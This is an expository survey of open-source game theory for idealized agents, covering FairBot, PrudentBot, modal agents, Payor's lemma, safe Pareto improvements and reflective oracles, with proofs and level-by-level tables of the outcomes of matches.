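Even if players can't avoid conflicting commitments, they may be able to limit the damage. Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and colleagues construct programs for this purpose in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Each player submits a default program together with a renegotiation function, which takes an outcome and returns either the same outcome or a Pareto improvement on it. The combined program works as follows:

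1. Find the outcome that the players' default programs would produce.
2. Apply each player's renegotiation function to that outcome.
3. If all the functions return the same Pareto improvement, play the corresponding action.
4. Otherwise, or if the opponent does not renegotiate, do what the default program would do.

In the $3 game, two default programs that each demand $2 get nothing. If both renegotiation functions replace this outcome with demands of $1 each, each player gets $1. The improvement is "safe" because it leaves neither player worse off than the default outcome, whichever default programs they chose.

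The two functions may disagree, for example if each awards the larger share to its own player. The paper therefore also considers programs that accept a range of improvements. An outcome is efficient if it has no Pareto improvement. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does best to accept renegotiation at least as far as the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. The efficient outcomes of the $3 game give one player $1 and the other $2, so both players are guaranteed at least $1. In the $10 game, one efficient outcome gives a player nothing, so the guarantee is $0.

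The guarantee requires players to believe that opponents won't treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate, which may be false. If players who clash in the $3 game get $1 each, a player who demands $2 gets either $2 or $1, while a player who demands $1 always gets $1. Both players then have reason to demand $2, and the third dollar goes unclaimed. Renegotiation also doesn't help the agent that settles for $1 out of $10, because a 9–1 split is already efficient.

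### Dai's list of puzzles

In September 2023, Dai reviewed the theory in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, listing seven problems, including commitment races in logical time, the difficulty of making agents updateless about logical facts, and the lack of a definition of logical counterfactuals. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of them, judged that "most are wide open", and was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track.

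In another puzzle on the list, a few causal decision theorists live among a population of updateless agents. The agents meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma, and none can tell which type its partner is. The updateless agents cooperate because their partner is probably also updateless, and the causal decision theorists defect. If the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector, and a tenth of the population defects, then a cooperator averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 and a defector averages 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The causal decision theorists therefore have no reason to become updateless.

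Work on these problems has continued. One of Demski's collaborators replied to Dai that the two were using logical inductors to formalize updatelessness about logical facts, and had themselves run into commitment races and the problem of logical counterfactuals. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

The most detailed reply to Dai came from a researcher working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot model their surroundings completely. The researcher proposed that each agent start by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lower its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members are asking for. Two agents that lower their demands at a similar pace reach an efficient outcome, but they may defect against each other if their paces are very different.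 The researcher withdrew some earlier, stronger claims during the exchange, and Dai did not change the verdict.

An agent in this scheme can still gain by lowering its demands more slowly than its opponent. The researcher argues that no theory could remove this kind of advantage. In Chicken, an agent following any sensible theory swerves against a rock that always goes straight. If an ideal theory led to a single outcome in every game, two agents that followed it would have to treat each other symmetrically, for instance by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Each would then win half the time, while the rock would beat either of them every time.

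## Cooperation by proof without limits on computation, from 2013

CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and a program that runs its opponent and copies its move never finishes against another program of the same kind. In 2010 Slepnev posted a program on LessWrong that avoids both faults by looking for a proof of what its opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues named it FairBot and developed a general theory of such programs, beginning at a workshop in Berkeley in April 2013.

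```
FairBot, given the opponent's text:
    if PA proves that the opponent returns C when given my text, return C
    otherwise, return D
```

A search through all PA proofs never ends if the proof sought doesn't exist, so these agents consult a halting oracle. LaVictoire and colleagues treat the oracle as a simplification, since Löb's theorem also has versions for proofs of limited length.

FairBot cannot be exploited as long as PA proves only true statements, because it returns C only when PA proves that its opponent returns C.

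### Why two FairBots cooperate

When FairBot meets another FairBot, each returns C if PA proves that the other does. Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate, though it seems equally consistent for both to defect because neither has a proof about the other. Barasz and colleagues give a version of the proof that also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 returns C against FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 returns C against FairBot 1".

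1. PA ⊢ □A → B and PA ⊢ □B → A. Both can be read off the source code.
2. PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
3. PA ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B), from steps 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs return C. Neither has to run the other, so the copiers' regress never starts.

The proof uses only what the two programs do, so they can be in different programming languages. They can even search for proofs in different theories. A FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". But the false axiom lets a program exploit the first FairBot by returning C if PA proves 0 = 1 and D otherwise.

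*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the resulting program equilibrium. If one player submits FairBot, the other can get 2 by submitting it too. To get 3, the other player would need a program that defects while FairBot cooperates, and no such program exists. Unlike CliqueBot's equilibrium, this one still holds if one player's code contains an extra space.

Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Real agents rarely have a perfectly reliable way to exchange source code, and the proof searches may take impossibly long.

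### PrudentBot

CooperateBot is the program that always returns C, and DefectBot is the one that always returns D. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3.

Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this generosity as a virtue, using the example of a person who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, with the virus as CooperateBot. Nobody thinks the person should infect their friends to repay the virus. It would be different if the virus could predict the person's behavior and mutate accordingly.

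PrudentBot adds a second check to FairBot's. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

```
PrudentBot, given the opponent's text:
    if PA proves that the opponent returns C against me,
       and PA+1 proves that the opponent returns D against DefectBot, return C
    otherwise, return D
```

The first check makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason that FairBot is. The second tests whether the opponent ever defects. CooperateBot never does, so it fails this check, and PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

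The second check needs the stronger theory because FairBot returns D against DefectBot when PA has no proof that DefectBot returns C. Confirming this requires proving that a sentence has no PA proof, which PA can't do if it is consistent. PA+1 can, because it assumes that PA is consistent, and PA proves that DefectBot returns D, so it can't also prove that DefectBot returns C. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

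Using PA+1 for both checks doesn't work either. PrudentBot would then defect against DefectBot only because a search in PA+1 had failed, and proving that the search fails would take PA+2. This version cooperates with FairBot but not with itself. Using a theory stronger than PA+1 for the second check alone does no harm and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot both act on what PA can prove about their opponent's actions. Barasz and colleagues define a general class of such programs, called modal agents. Write X(Z) for the action that X returns against Z. Then X is a modal agent if PA proves, for every opponent Z,

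[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]),

where Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents, and φ is a formula built from "and", "or", "not", "if" and □. Every statement about an action has to be inside a box. An agent that refers to no simpler agents has rank 0, and any other modal agent has a higher rank than the agents it refers to. This prevents an endless chain of references.

With Con for the sentence "PA is consistent", the two programs are:

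- FairBot: [FB(Z) = C] ↔ □[Z(FB) = C]
- PrudentBot: [PB(Z) = C] ↔ □[Z(PB) = C] and □(Con → [Z(DB) = D])

The second box in PrudentBot's formula expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that Con implies the sentence.

A match between two modal agents gives two equations, one for each program's action. Substituting one into the other leaves a single equation of the form p ↔ φ(p), where p is the statement that the first program cooperates. When p occurs in φ only inside boxes, the modal fixed-point theorem guarantees a sentence ψ, not containing p, for which PA proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). The theorem also guarantees that PA proves any two such sentences equivalent, so each match has exactly one solution.

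For two FairBots, the equation is p ↔ □□p. Any theorem of PA, such as 0 = 0, solves it, so they cooperate. For FairBot against DefectBot, the equation is p ↔ □(0 = 1), which is already solved because p does not occur on the right. PA does not prove 0 = 1, so FairBot defects.

A simple copier follows the rule [X(Z) = C] ↔ [Z(X) = C]. The opponent's action is outside a box, so the copier is not a modal agent and the theorem doesn't apply to it. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent either, because it may treat two programs differently even if PA proves that they take the same action against every opponent. Every modal agent treats such programs alike.

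### Working out a match level by level

One can find the outcome of a match without writing any proofs, by calculating the actions at each of a series of levels numbered from 0.

1. At level 0, count every boxed statement □P as true.
2. At any higher level, count □P as true if P was true at every lower level, and otherwise as false.
3. Use the formulas to work out each program's action at that level. Do the same for any simpler matches that the formulas refer to, such as the opponent against DefectBot.
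4. Stop when every box has the same value at two successive levels. The actions at that point are the programs' real actions.

The lower levels fully determine the boxes at each level, so the solution is unique. The procedure must also end, because a box that becomes false stays false. Each box therefore changes at most once, and when none changes from one level to the next, none will change again.

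Level 0 is an imaginary situation in which PA proves everything, including 0 = 1. Con is therefore false at level 0 and true at every level above it, so PrudentBot's second check ignores what happens at level 0. Here are the first program's actions in seven matches:

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Real actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D, D |
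| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C, C |
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C, C |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D, D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D, C |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C, C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C | C, C |

In the first row, FairBot's box is true at level 0, so it returns C. DefectBot returned D at level 0, so from level 1 on the box is false and FairBot returns D. When two FairBots meet, both return C at level 0. This makes both boxes true at level 1, so both return C again, and so on.

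PrudentBot takes longer to settle against CooperateBot. Its first check always succeeds, but its second check requires the opponent to have returned D against DefectBot at every lower level except level 0. The second check succeeds at level 1 because there are no such levels, then fails at level 2 because CooperateBot returned C against DefectBot at level 1.

PrudentBot's second check against FairBot uses the first row of the table. FairBot returns D against DefectBot at every level except 0, which PA+1 excludes, so the check always succeeds. If PrudentBot used PA instead of PA+1, level 0 would count, and because FairBot returns C there, the check would fail from level 1 on and PrudentBot would defect.

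A statement of this kind is a theorem of PA if it is true at every level, and a theorem of PA+n if it is true from level n on. So PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2. If PA proves only true statements, so do all these theories, which means that the action a program settles on is the one it actually takes.

Logicians call the levels possible worlds in a Kripke model. LaVictoire and colleagues published a Haskell program that uses this approach to calculate outcomes. In 2026 A. M. Berns formalized modal agents in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Duclaux and colleagues describe Berns's library as the closest earlier work to their own, but it does not include proof lengths because it uses provability with no limit on proof length.

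The same method determines the outcome of a match between a copier and an opposer if both act on proofs. FairBot can be the copier, and the opposer can be an agent that returns C if PA proves that its opponent returns D, and otherwise returns D.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | C | C | D | D |
| **Opposer** | C | D | D | D |

FairBot and the opposer both defect. The original copier and opposer had no consistent solution, but this opposer returns C only if it finds a proof in PA that FairBot returns D. FairBot does return D, but PA can't prove it, so the opposer returns D too instead of doing the opposite.

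### Code that looks cooperative and always defects

Andrew Critch's IndignationBot, described in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1*, is meant to punish only opponents who would defect even if it were nice to them:

```
IndignationBot, given the opponent's text:
    if PA proves "if I return C, the opponent returns D", return D
    otherwise, return C
```

*The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* proves that IndignationBot defects against CooperateBot, which always returns C, even though it looks as though IndignationBot should cooperate. Let P be the sentence "IndignationBot returns D".

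1. Suppose PA proves P. Then it also proves "if IndignationBot returns C, the opponent returns D", because the first half is false.
2. IndignationBot finds this proof and returns D, so P is true.
3. PA can establish this from the source code, so PA ⊢ □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

The argument doesn't use the opponent's code, so IndignationBot defects against everyone, just like DefectBot. Evaluating IndignationBot level by level gives the same result. At level 0 its box is true, so it returns D. At each higher level, "if I return C, the opponent returns D" was true at every lower level because IndignationBot never returned C, so it returns D again.

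IndignationBot acts on a spurious proof, like the one that makes an agent take 5 dollars instead of 10. FairBot's proof is also self-fulfilling, but it leads to cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to return C and returns D by default. IndignationBot needs a proof to return D and returns C by default. So which action the designer makes depend on a proof can matter more than how friendly the condition sounds.

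### No modal agent is best against every opponent

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every match in the table. No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write a program that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. This opponent has to recognize X's text. Modal agents respond only to behavior, so this argument doesn't rule out a best agent among them, but Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to one.

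Modal agents can punish each other for sensible behavior, such as defecting against DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, but PrudentBot gets 0 because it defects against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, some third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. *Modal combat* uses TrollBot to show that no agent can both avoid exploitation and win cooperation from every program that is willing to cooperate with someone.

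Matches between modal agents can also fail to show that a program is unsafe. JustBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two take the same action against every opponent. No modal agent can treat them differently, and any ranking based only on matches between modal agents would rate them equally. But the proof establishes only how the opponent treats FairBot, so a program that compares texts could cooperate with FairBot alone and exploit JustBot.

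The remaining obstacle is that some opponents cooperate too late. For any number K, WaitFairBot returns D against everyone at levels 0 to K. At higher levels it returns C if its opponent has returned C at every lower level from K on. If a modal agent has settled on D against DefectBot by level K, it also returns D against WaitFairBot at level K, because WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot up to that level. Both then defect at every higher level. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore also defects against WaitFairBot when K is large enough. Using PA+n in place of PA lets an agent wait longer, but any fixed n is too small for some K.

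PrudentBot's design is hard to simplify, because every modal agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot needs to test its opponent against some third program, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot. An agent without such a test, called a rank-0 agent, acts only on what PA proves about its opponent's action against it. Suppose PA proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. The agent therefore acts the same way against both and cooperates with CooperateBot too.

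A weaker standard of optimality may still be possible. Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough for the opponents it is likely to meet in practice, which probably don't include TrollBot or JustBot, but they found no formal way to express this. They also point out that the prisoner's dilemma is unusually easy because it has one obvious cooperative outcome. In games with several, programs like FairBot don't help the players solve the coordination or bargaining problem that remains.

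### Payor's lemma

The proof that two FairBots cooperate is short only because it relies on Löb's theorem, whose own proof needs the odd sentence L ("if L is provable, then P"). James Payor found a lemma that can take the theorem's place here and doesn't need such a sentence:

If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Critch gives this reading in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". A group is trustworthy if □x → x, which means that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma says that if a group cooperates whenever it verifies that it is trustworthy, then it cooperates. The proof takes six lines:

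1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x). If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone.
2. PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy.
3. PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. PA ⊢ □x → x, from steps 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. PA ⊢ □(□x → x). Since step 4 is a theorem, PA proves that it is provable.
6. PA ⊢ x, from steps 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem would give step 6 directly from step 4. The proof of Payor's lemma instead uses the lemma's stronger assumption a second time. It needs only facts (a) and (b) about the box, that PA proves that its theorems are provable and can combine proofs. It does not need fact (c) or the diagonal lemma.

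In February 2023 Critch used the lemma in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* to prove that three agents cooperate, each using its own proof system that includes PA. Let E be the sentence "all three cooperate", and let □ᴱX mean that all three systems prove X. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □ᴱE → E, that is, "if we can all prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone does". If every agent follows this rule, then □ᴱ(□ᴱE → E) → E. This is the lemma's assumption, so all three cooperate. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic in this proof, compared with about 18 in one that first proves Löb's theorem.

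The result assumes that every member follows this rule and that they have all agreed in advance on what counts as cooperation. One commenter worried that an agent would also cooperate if it could prove that E has no proof, because □ᴱE → E would then be trivially true. This can't happen if all three agents use PA. If one of them always defects, PA refutes E, so proving □ᴱE → E would amount to proving that E has no proof. PA can't prove that, so the other two defect.

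But the rule is less safe if the agents use different systems. An agent that uses PA+1 can prove that PA does not prove E. If another member uses PA, the first agent can therefore prove □ᴱE → E, and it cooperates even though the third member defects.

A version for two players makes the choice look more like reasoning about consequences. The agent cooperates if it can prove "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If A is the sentence "I cooperate" and B is "my opponent cooperates", the rule is A ↔ □(□A → B). *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a March 2026 post, calls this program the Payorian FairBot and describes it as easier to understand than FairBot, because the proof that two copies cooperate goes two possible worlds deep instead of four.

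But it is the same program as FairBot. Its condition has the form □(…), so by fact (c), if A is true, A is also provable, and provably so. Together with □(□A → B), this gives □B. Conversely, □B implies □(□A → B), because a proved statement follows from anything. This reduces the rule to A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's. Commenters on Critch's post had worked this out in 2023, and "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", a follow-up to the March post, appeared in July 2026.

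One participant in the 2023 discussion dislikes proofs based on Löb's theorem because they make cooperation self-fulfilling. This person would prefer agents that recognize that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it. The two definitions give the same program, so Payor's lemma changes only the explanation for the program's behavior.

Another idea from the March discussion was a version of PrudentBot that needs no third program. It would cooperate if PA proves both "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and "if I provably defect, my opponent defects". The post's author later found a problem that "seems fatal". At level 0, every statement is provable, including that the new program defects, but FairBot cooperates. The second condition therefore fails from level 1 on, and the program defects against FairBot. The original PrudentBot avoids this by using PA+1 for its second check.

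*Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) notes that Slepnev's original definition also reduces to A ↔ □B, and asks whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is equivalent to FairBot. A commenter gave a counterexample, the agent A ↔ □□B, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot, this agent returns C at levels 0 and 1 and D from level 2 onward. PrudentBot defects against it because PrudentBot's second check ignores only level 0. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for that check would cooperate.

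*Comparing Payor & Löb*, a post of November 2025, treats this sensitivity as a serious weakness. Whether an agent reasons in PA or PA+1 shouldn't matter much if it is nearly certain that both are sound, but the difference can decide whether two agents cooperate. Using probabilities might help, but Löb's theorem doesn't hold for them, since an agent can be confident that its beliefs about x are accurate and still think x unlikely. The post suggests that Payor's lemma may be easier to extend to probabilities, although its author had not found a decision procedure based on it.

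## Oracles that answer self-referential questions at random, from 2015

A copier and an opposer have no consistent solution if each has to return a definite action. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to copy player 2 and wins if the choices match, while player 2 wants to do the opposite and wins if they differ. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability.

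Game theory gets this result by treating players as special objects that can randomize, but it doesn't explain how a program that reasons about its opponent would do so. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explained this with an imaginary device that answers some questions at random. The device also solved an older problem about players who learn.

### Learning about opponents who are also learning

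Suppose the same players play a game repeatedly without knowing each other's strategies. A Bayesian player starts by assigning probabilities to a set of strategies that the others might be using, updates them after every round, and always plays the best reply to its current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, provided that each one's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give a positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use.

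The condition is hard to meet because the opponents are Bayesian players too, so the set of strategies has to include the best replies of players who are themselves considering that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example of a set that meets the condition in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best reply to such opponents is to cooperate until they seem likely enough to defect soon, then defect forever, and this strategy is also in the set. If "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last action, is added, the set no longer meets the condition because the best reply may be outside it.

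The set of all computable strategies doesn't work either. A player who considers all of them and makes the best reply has a strategy that no program can compute, so the set leaves it out.

John Nachbar found a more general obstacle in 1997. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, present the result, in repeated games such as matching pennies no set of strategies has all four of these properties:

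- Players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, produce another strategy in the set.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the first strategy takes with more than some minimum probability.
- Every player always has a nearly best reply in the set.

The same diagonal argument, applied to learning, shows the conflict. Suppose player 1's best reply is a deterministic strategy s. By the second property, player 2 could be using the strategy that does the opposite of s in every round. Player 1 then loses every round, but would win every round after learning to predict player 2.

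Dean Foster and Peyton Young published another negative result in 2001. A rational player in matching pennies randomizes only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. Adding a small random real number to each payoff gives an exact tie probability zero, so both players choose definite actions. If they could predict each other, whoever was about to lose would switch. So they either fail to learn to predict each other or fail to act rationally on their predictions.

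### The program that does the opposite

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M always halts and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers 0.
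- If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of answering 1.

Fallenstein and colleagues test the definition on a program that tries to prove the oracle wrong:

```
Liar:
    ask the oracle whether Liar outputs 1 with probability above 1/2
    if the answer is 1, output 0
    if the answer is 0, output 1
```

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that Liar outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

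1. If 1 − a is greater than ½, the oracle has to answer 1. Then a = 1 and 1 − a = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If 1 − a is less than ½, the oracle has to answer 0. Then a = 0 and 1 − a = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − a = ½. The oracle may then answer at random, and a = ½ is consistent.

If Liar asked about 0.3 instead of ½, the same reasoning would give a = 0.7, and Liar would output 1 with probability 0.3. Random answers give Liar a consistent solution, but they don't guarantee that every program has only one. A program that outputs whatever the oracle answers about it has three consistent solutions when it asks about ½. It can always output 1, always output 0, or output each half the time.

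The oracle still provides useful predictions. A program can estimate any other program's probability of outputting 1 to any precision by asking about ½, then ¼ or ¾, and so on. But it can't test whether the probability exactly equals a particular number, which it would need to do to contradict the oracle.

If a program M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat M's probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5, as long as the oracle's answers are consistent.

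### Why such an oracle exists

One program's paradox is easy to resolve, but the oracle has to answer every question about every program at once. The existence proof starts with two lists. One contains the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each question, and the other contains each program's probability of outputting 1. The lists can start with any probabilities. They are then updated as follows:

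1. For each question about M and p, compare p with M's listed probability. The new probability of answering 1 is 1 if M's is greater, 0 if it is less, and any number from 0 to 1 if they are equal.
2. For each program, look one step ahead. If it halts, its new probability is 1 or 0, depending on its output. If it takes an ordinary step, use the listed probability for its next state. If it tosses a coin or consults the oracle, average the listed probabilities of the two possible next states, weighted by how likely each is.

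A pair of lists describes a reflective oracle if it can be updated to itself. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem allows an update to have several possible results, provided that any average of two possible results is also possible and that the results do not jump across a gap. Without the rule for ties, the correct answer about Liar would jump from 0 to 1 as Liar's probability passed ½, skipping the only consistent value.

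The proof doesn't give a way to find the oracle. For a finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more concrete method, provided that the programs involved ask only questions in the set and there is a limit on how many they ask. They construct an ordinary game in which some players' probabilities of choosing 1 are the oracle's probabilities of answering 1. Any method for finding the game's Nash equilibria therefore also finds suitable probabilities for the oracle's answers.

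### Two players with one oracle

To choose between actions 1 and 0, an agent constructs a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(expected payoff of action 1 − expected payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2,

where payoffs are between 0 and 1. This is greater than ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether E outputs 1 with probability above ½, and takes the action given by the answer. The agents never have to run each other to decide, so the copiers' endless regress doesn't arise.

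In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the two choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner's payoff is 1 and the loser's is 0. Let action 1 be heads, and let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose heads. Player 1's expected payoff is y for heads and 1 − y for tails, so player 1's program outputs 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. Player 2's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. Player 1 therefore asks the oracle whether player 2 is more likely to choose heads than tails, while player 2 asks whether player 1 is more likely to choose tails than heads. Each player chooses heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no.

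If y were greater than ½, player 1 would always choose heads, so player 2 would always choose tails and y would be 0. If y were less than ½, player 1 would always choose tails, so player 2 would always choose heads and y would be 1. So y = ½, and the same argument shows that x = ½. The oracle's answers supply the randomness, so the players reach the Nash equilibrium without a separate rule for randomizing.

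Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this works for any finite number of players with two actions each, and explain how to extend it to more actions. The agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it.

*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) points out that reflective oracles change the model of computation, whereas an ordinary random number generator doesn't make it possible to predict every program's next move exactly.

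### Agents that contain one another as hypotheses

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their set of hypotheses contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Such a program can also implement a Bayesian agent that considers the whole set, because the oracle lets the agent estimate the predictions of every hypothesis and compare its actions. The set therefore includes environments that contain other Bayesian agents considering the same set.

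They also proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the right answer, but nobody can tell in general how close the current guess is. The halting problem is a simple example. One can guess that a program never halts and change the guess if it does. The guess changes at most once, but while the program is still running, there is no general way to know whether it will change.

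To approximate an oracle, their algorithm numbers all the questions and works in stages:

1. At stage k, choose rough answers to the first k questions, with probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^k.
2. Run the programs in those questions for k steps, and check that their outputs so far don't contradict the rough answers.
3. If the answers pass, refine them and add the next question. If no refinement passes, go back and try different answers at an earlier stage.

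Each stage has only finitely many possible answers, and because a reflective oracle exists, some series of choices can be continued forever. The choice at each stage therefore changes only finitely many times.

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers in finite time. If one could, Liar could calculate the oracle's probability of answering 1 without consulting the oracle, then output 0 if that probability was above ½ and 1 otherwise. Liar's output would no longer be random, so the oracle would have to predict it with certainty, but Liar would output the opposite of the prediction.

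Agents can have a grain of truth and still fail to learn. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing what game they are in. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always chooses heads. Either player could win every round by changing strategy. But both start out nearly certain that any change would lead to a payoff of 0 forever, so they never try one and never discover that they are wrong.

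An agent using Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts as if that hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, their strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, even if they don't know the game at first.

Wyeth and colleagues point out that this result did not fully settle Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They supply the missing proof and show that it doesn't require the earlier paper's assumption that players know their opponents are Bayesian.

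The result is compatible with the two impossibility theorems because it doesn't meet their assumptions. Nachbar's third property fails. In round t, one strategy in the set uses the oracle to predict what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on the list, so each one takes the opposite action to this strategy in at least one round. Foster and Young's argument requires adding arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs, which the theorem excludes by requiring computable games. The oracle can also adjust the values it assigns to programs that never halt so that heads and tails seem exactly equally good. Foster and Young ruled out such ties, which are part of the reason the players learn to randomize.

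### Which equilibrium, and whose oracle

A game can have several equilibria, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one the agents play. The $3 bargaining game, for example, has three equilibria. Either player can demand $2 while the other demands $1, or both can choose between the two demands at random with equal probability, which gives each an average of $1. Each equilibrium has its own reflective oracles. The agents avoid a race to commit only because the choice of oracle has already determined who gets the larger share.

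The players also have to share an oracle. If player 1 used an oracle that favored player 1 and player 2 used one that favored player 2, both would demand $2 and get nothing. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for real players. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the agents defect. With the usual payoffs, which run from −1 to 3, defecting always gains one extra unit, or ¼ when the payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If action 1 is defecting, E outputs 1 with probability (¼ + 1)/2 = ⅝, so the oracle has to answer 1. The agents defect even against an exact copy, because they follow causal decision theory, which holds the opponent's action fixed. Two FairBots get 2 each in the same game, while these agents get 0 despite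 having a much more powerful device.

### Learners that predict themselves

An agent can also use the oracle to predict its own future actions. Wyeth and colleagues construct an agent that estimates the value of an action by predicting what it will do afterwards, instead of planning all its later actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops self-prediction into a theory of cooperation. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself, so its own action can be evidence about what similar agents do.

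In the prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin, such an agent expects the twin to make the same choice it does, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff. The agent is following evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that the agents don't need a special assumption that others resemble them. The agents use a Solomonoff prior, which gives more probability to universes that shorter programs can generate. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000, but describing an agent and its copy takes only slightly more than 1,000. The prior therefore favors universes with similar agents. The paper proves that under any such prior, beliefs about the agent and its environment are never fully independent.

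It also introduces an alternative to the reflective oracle, called a reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about one shared predictor:

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does program M output 1 with probability above p? | Does the predictor give the next bit a probability above p? |
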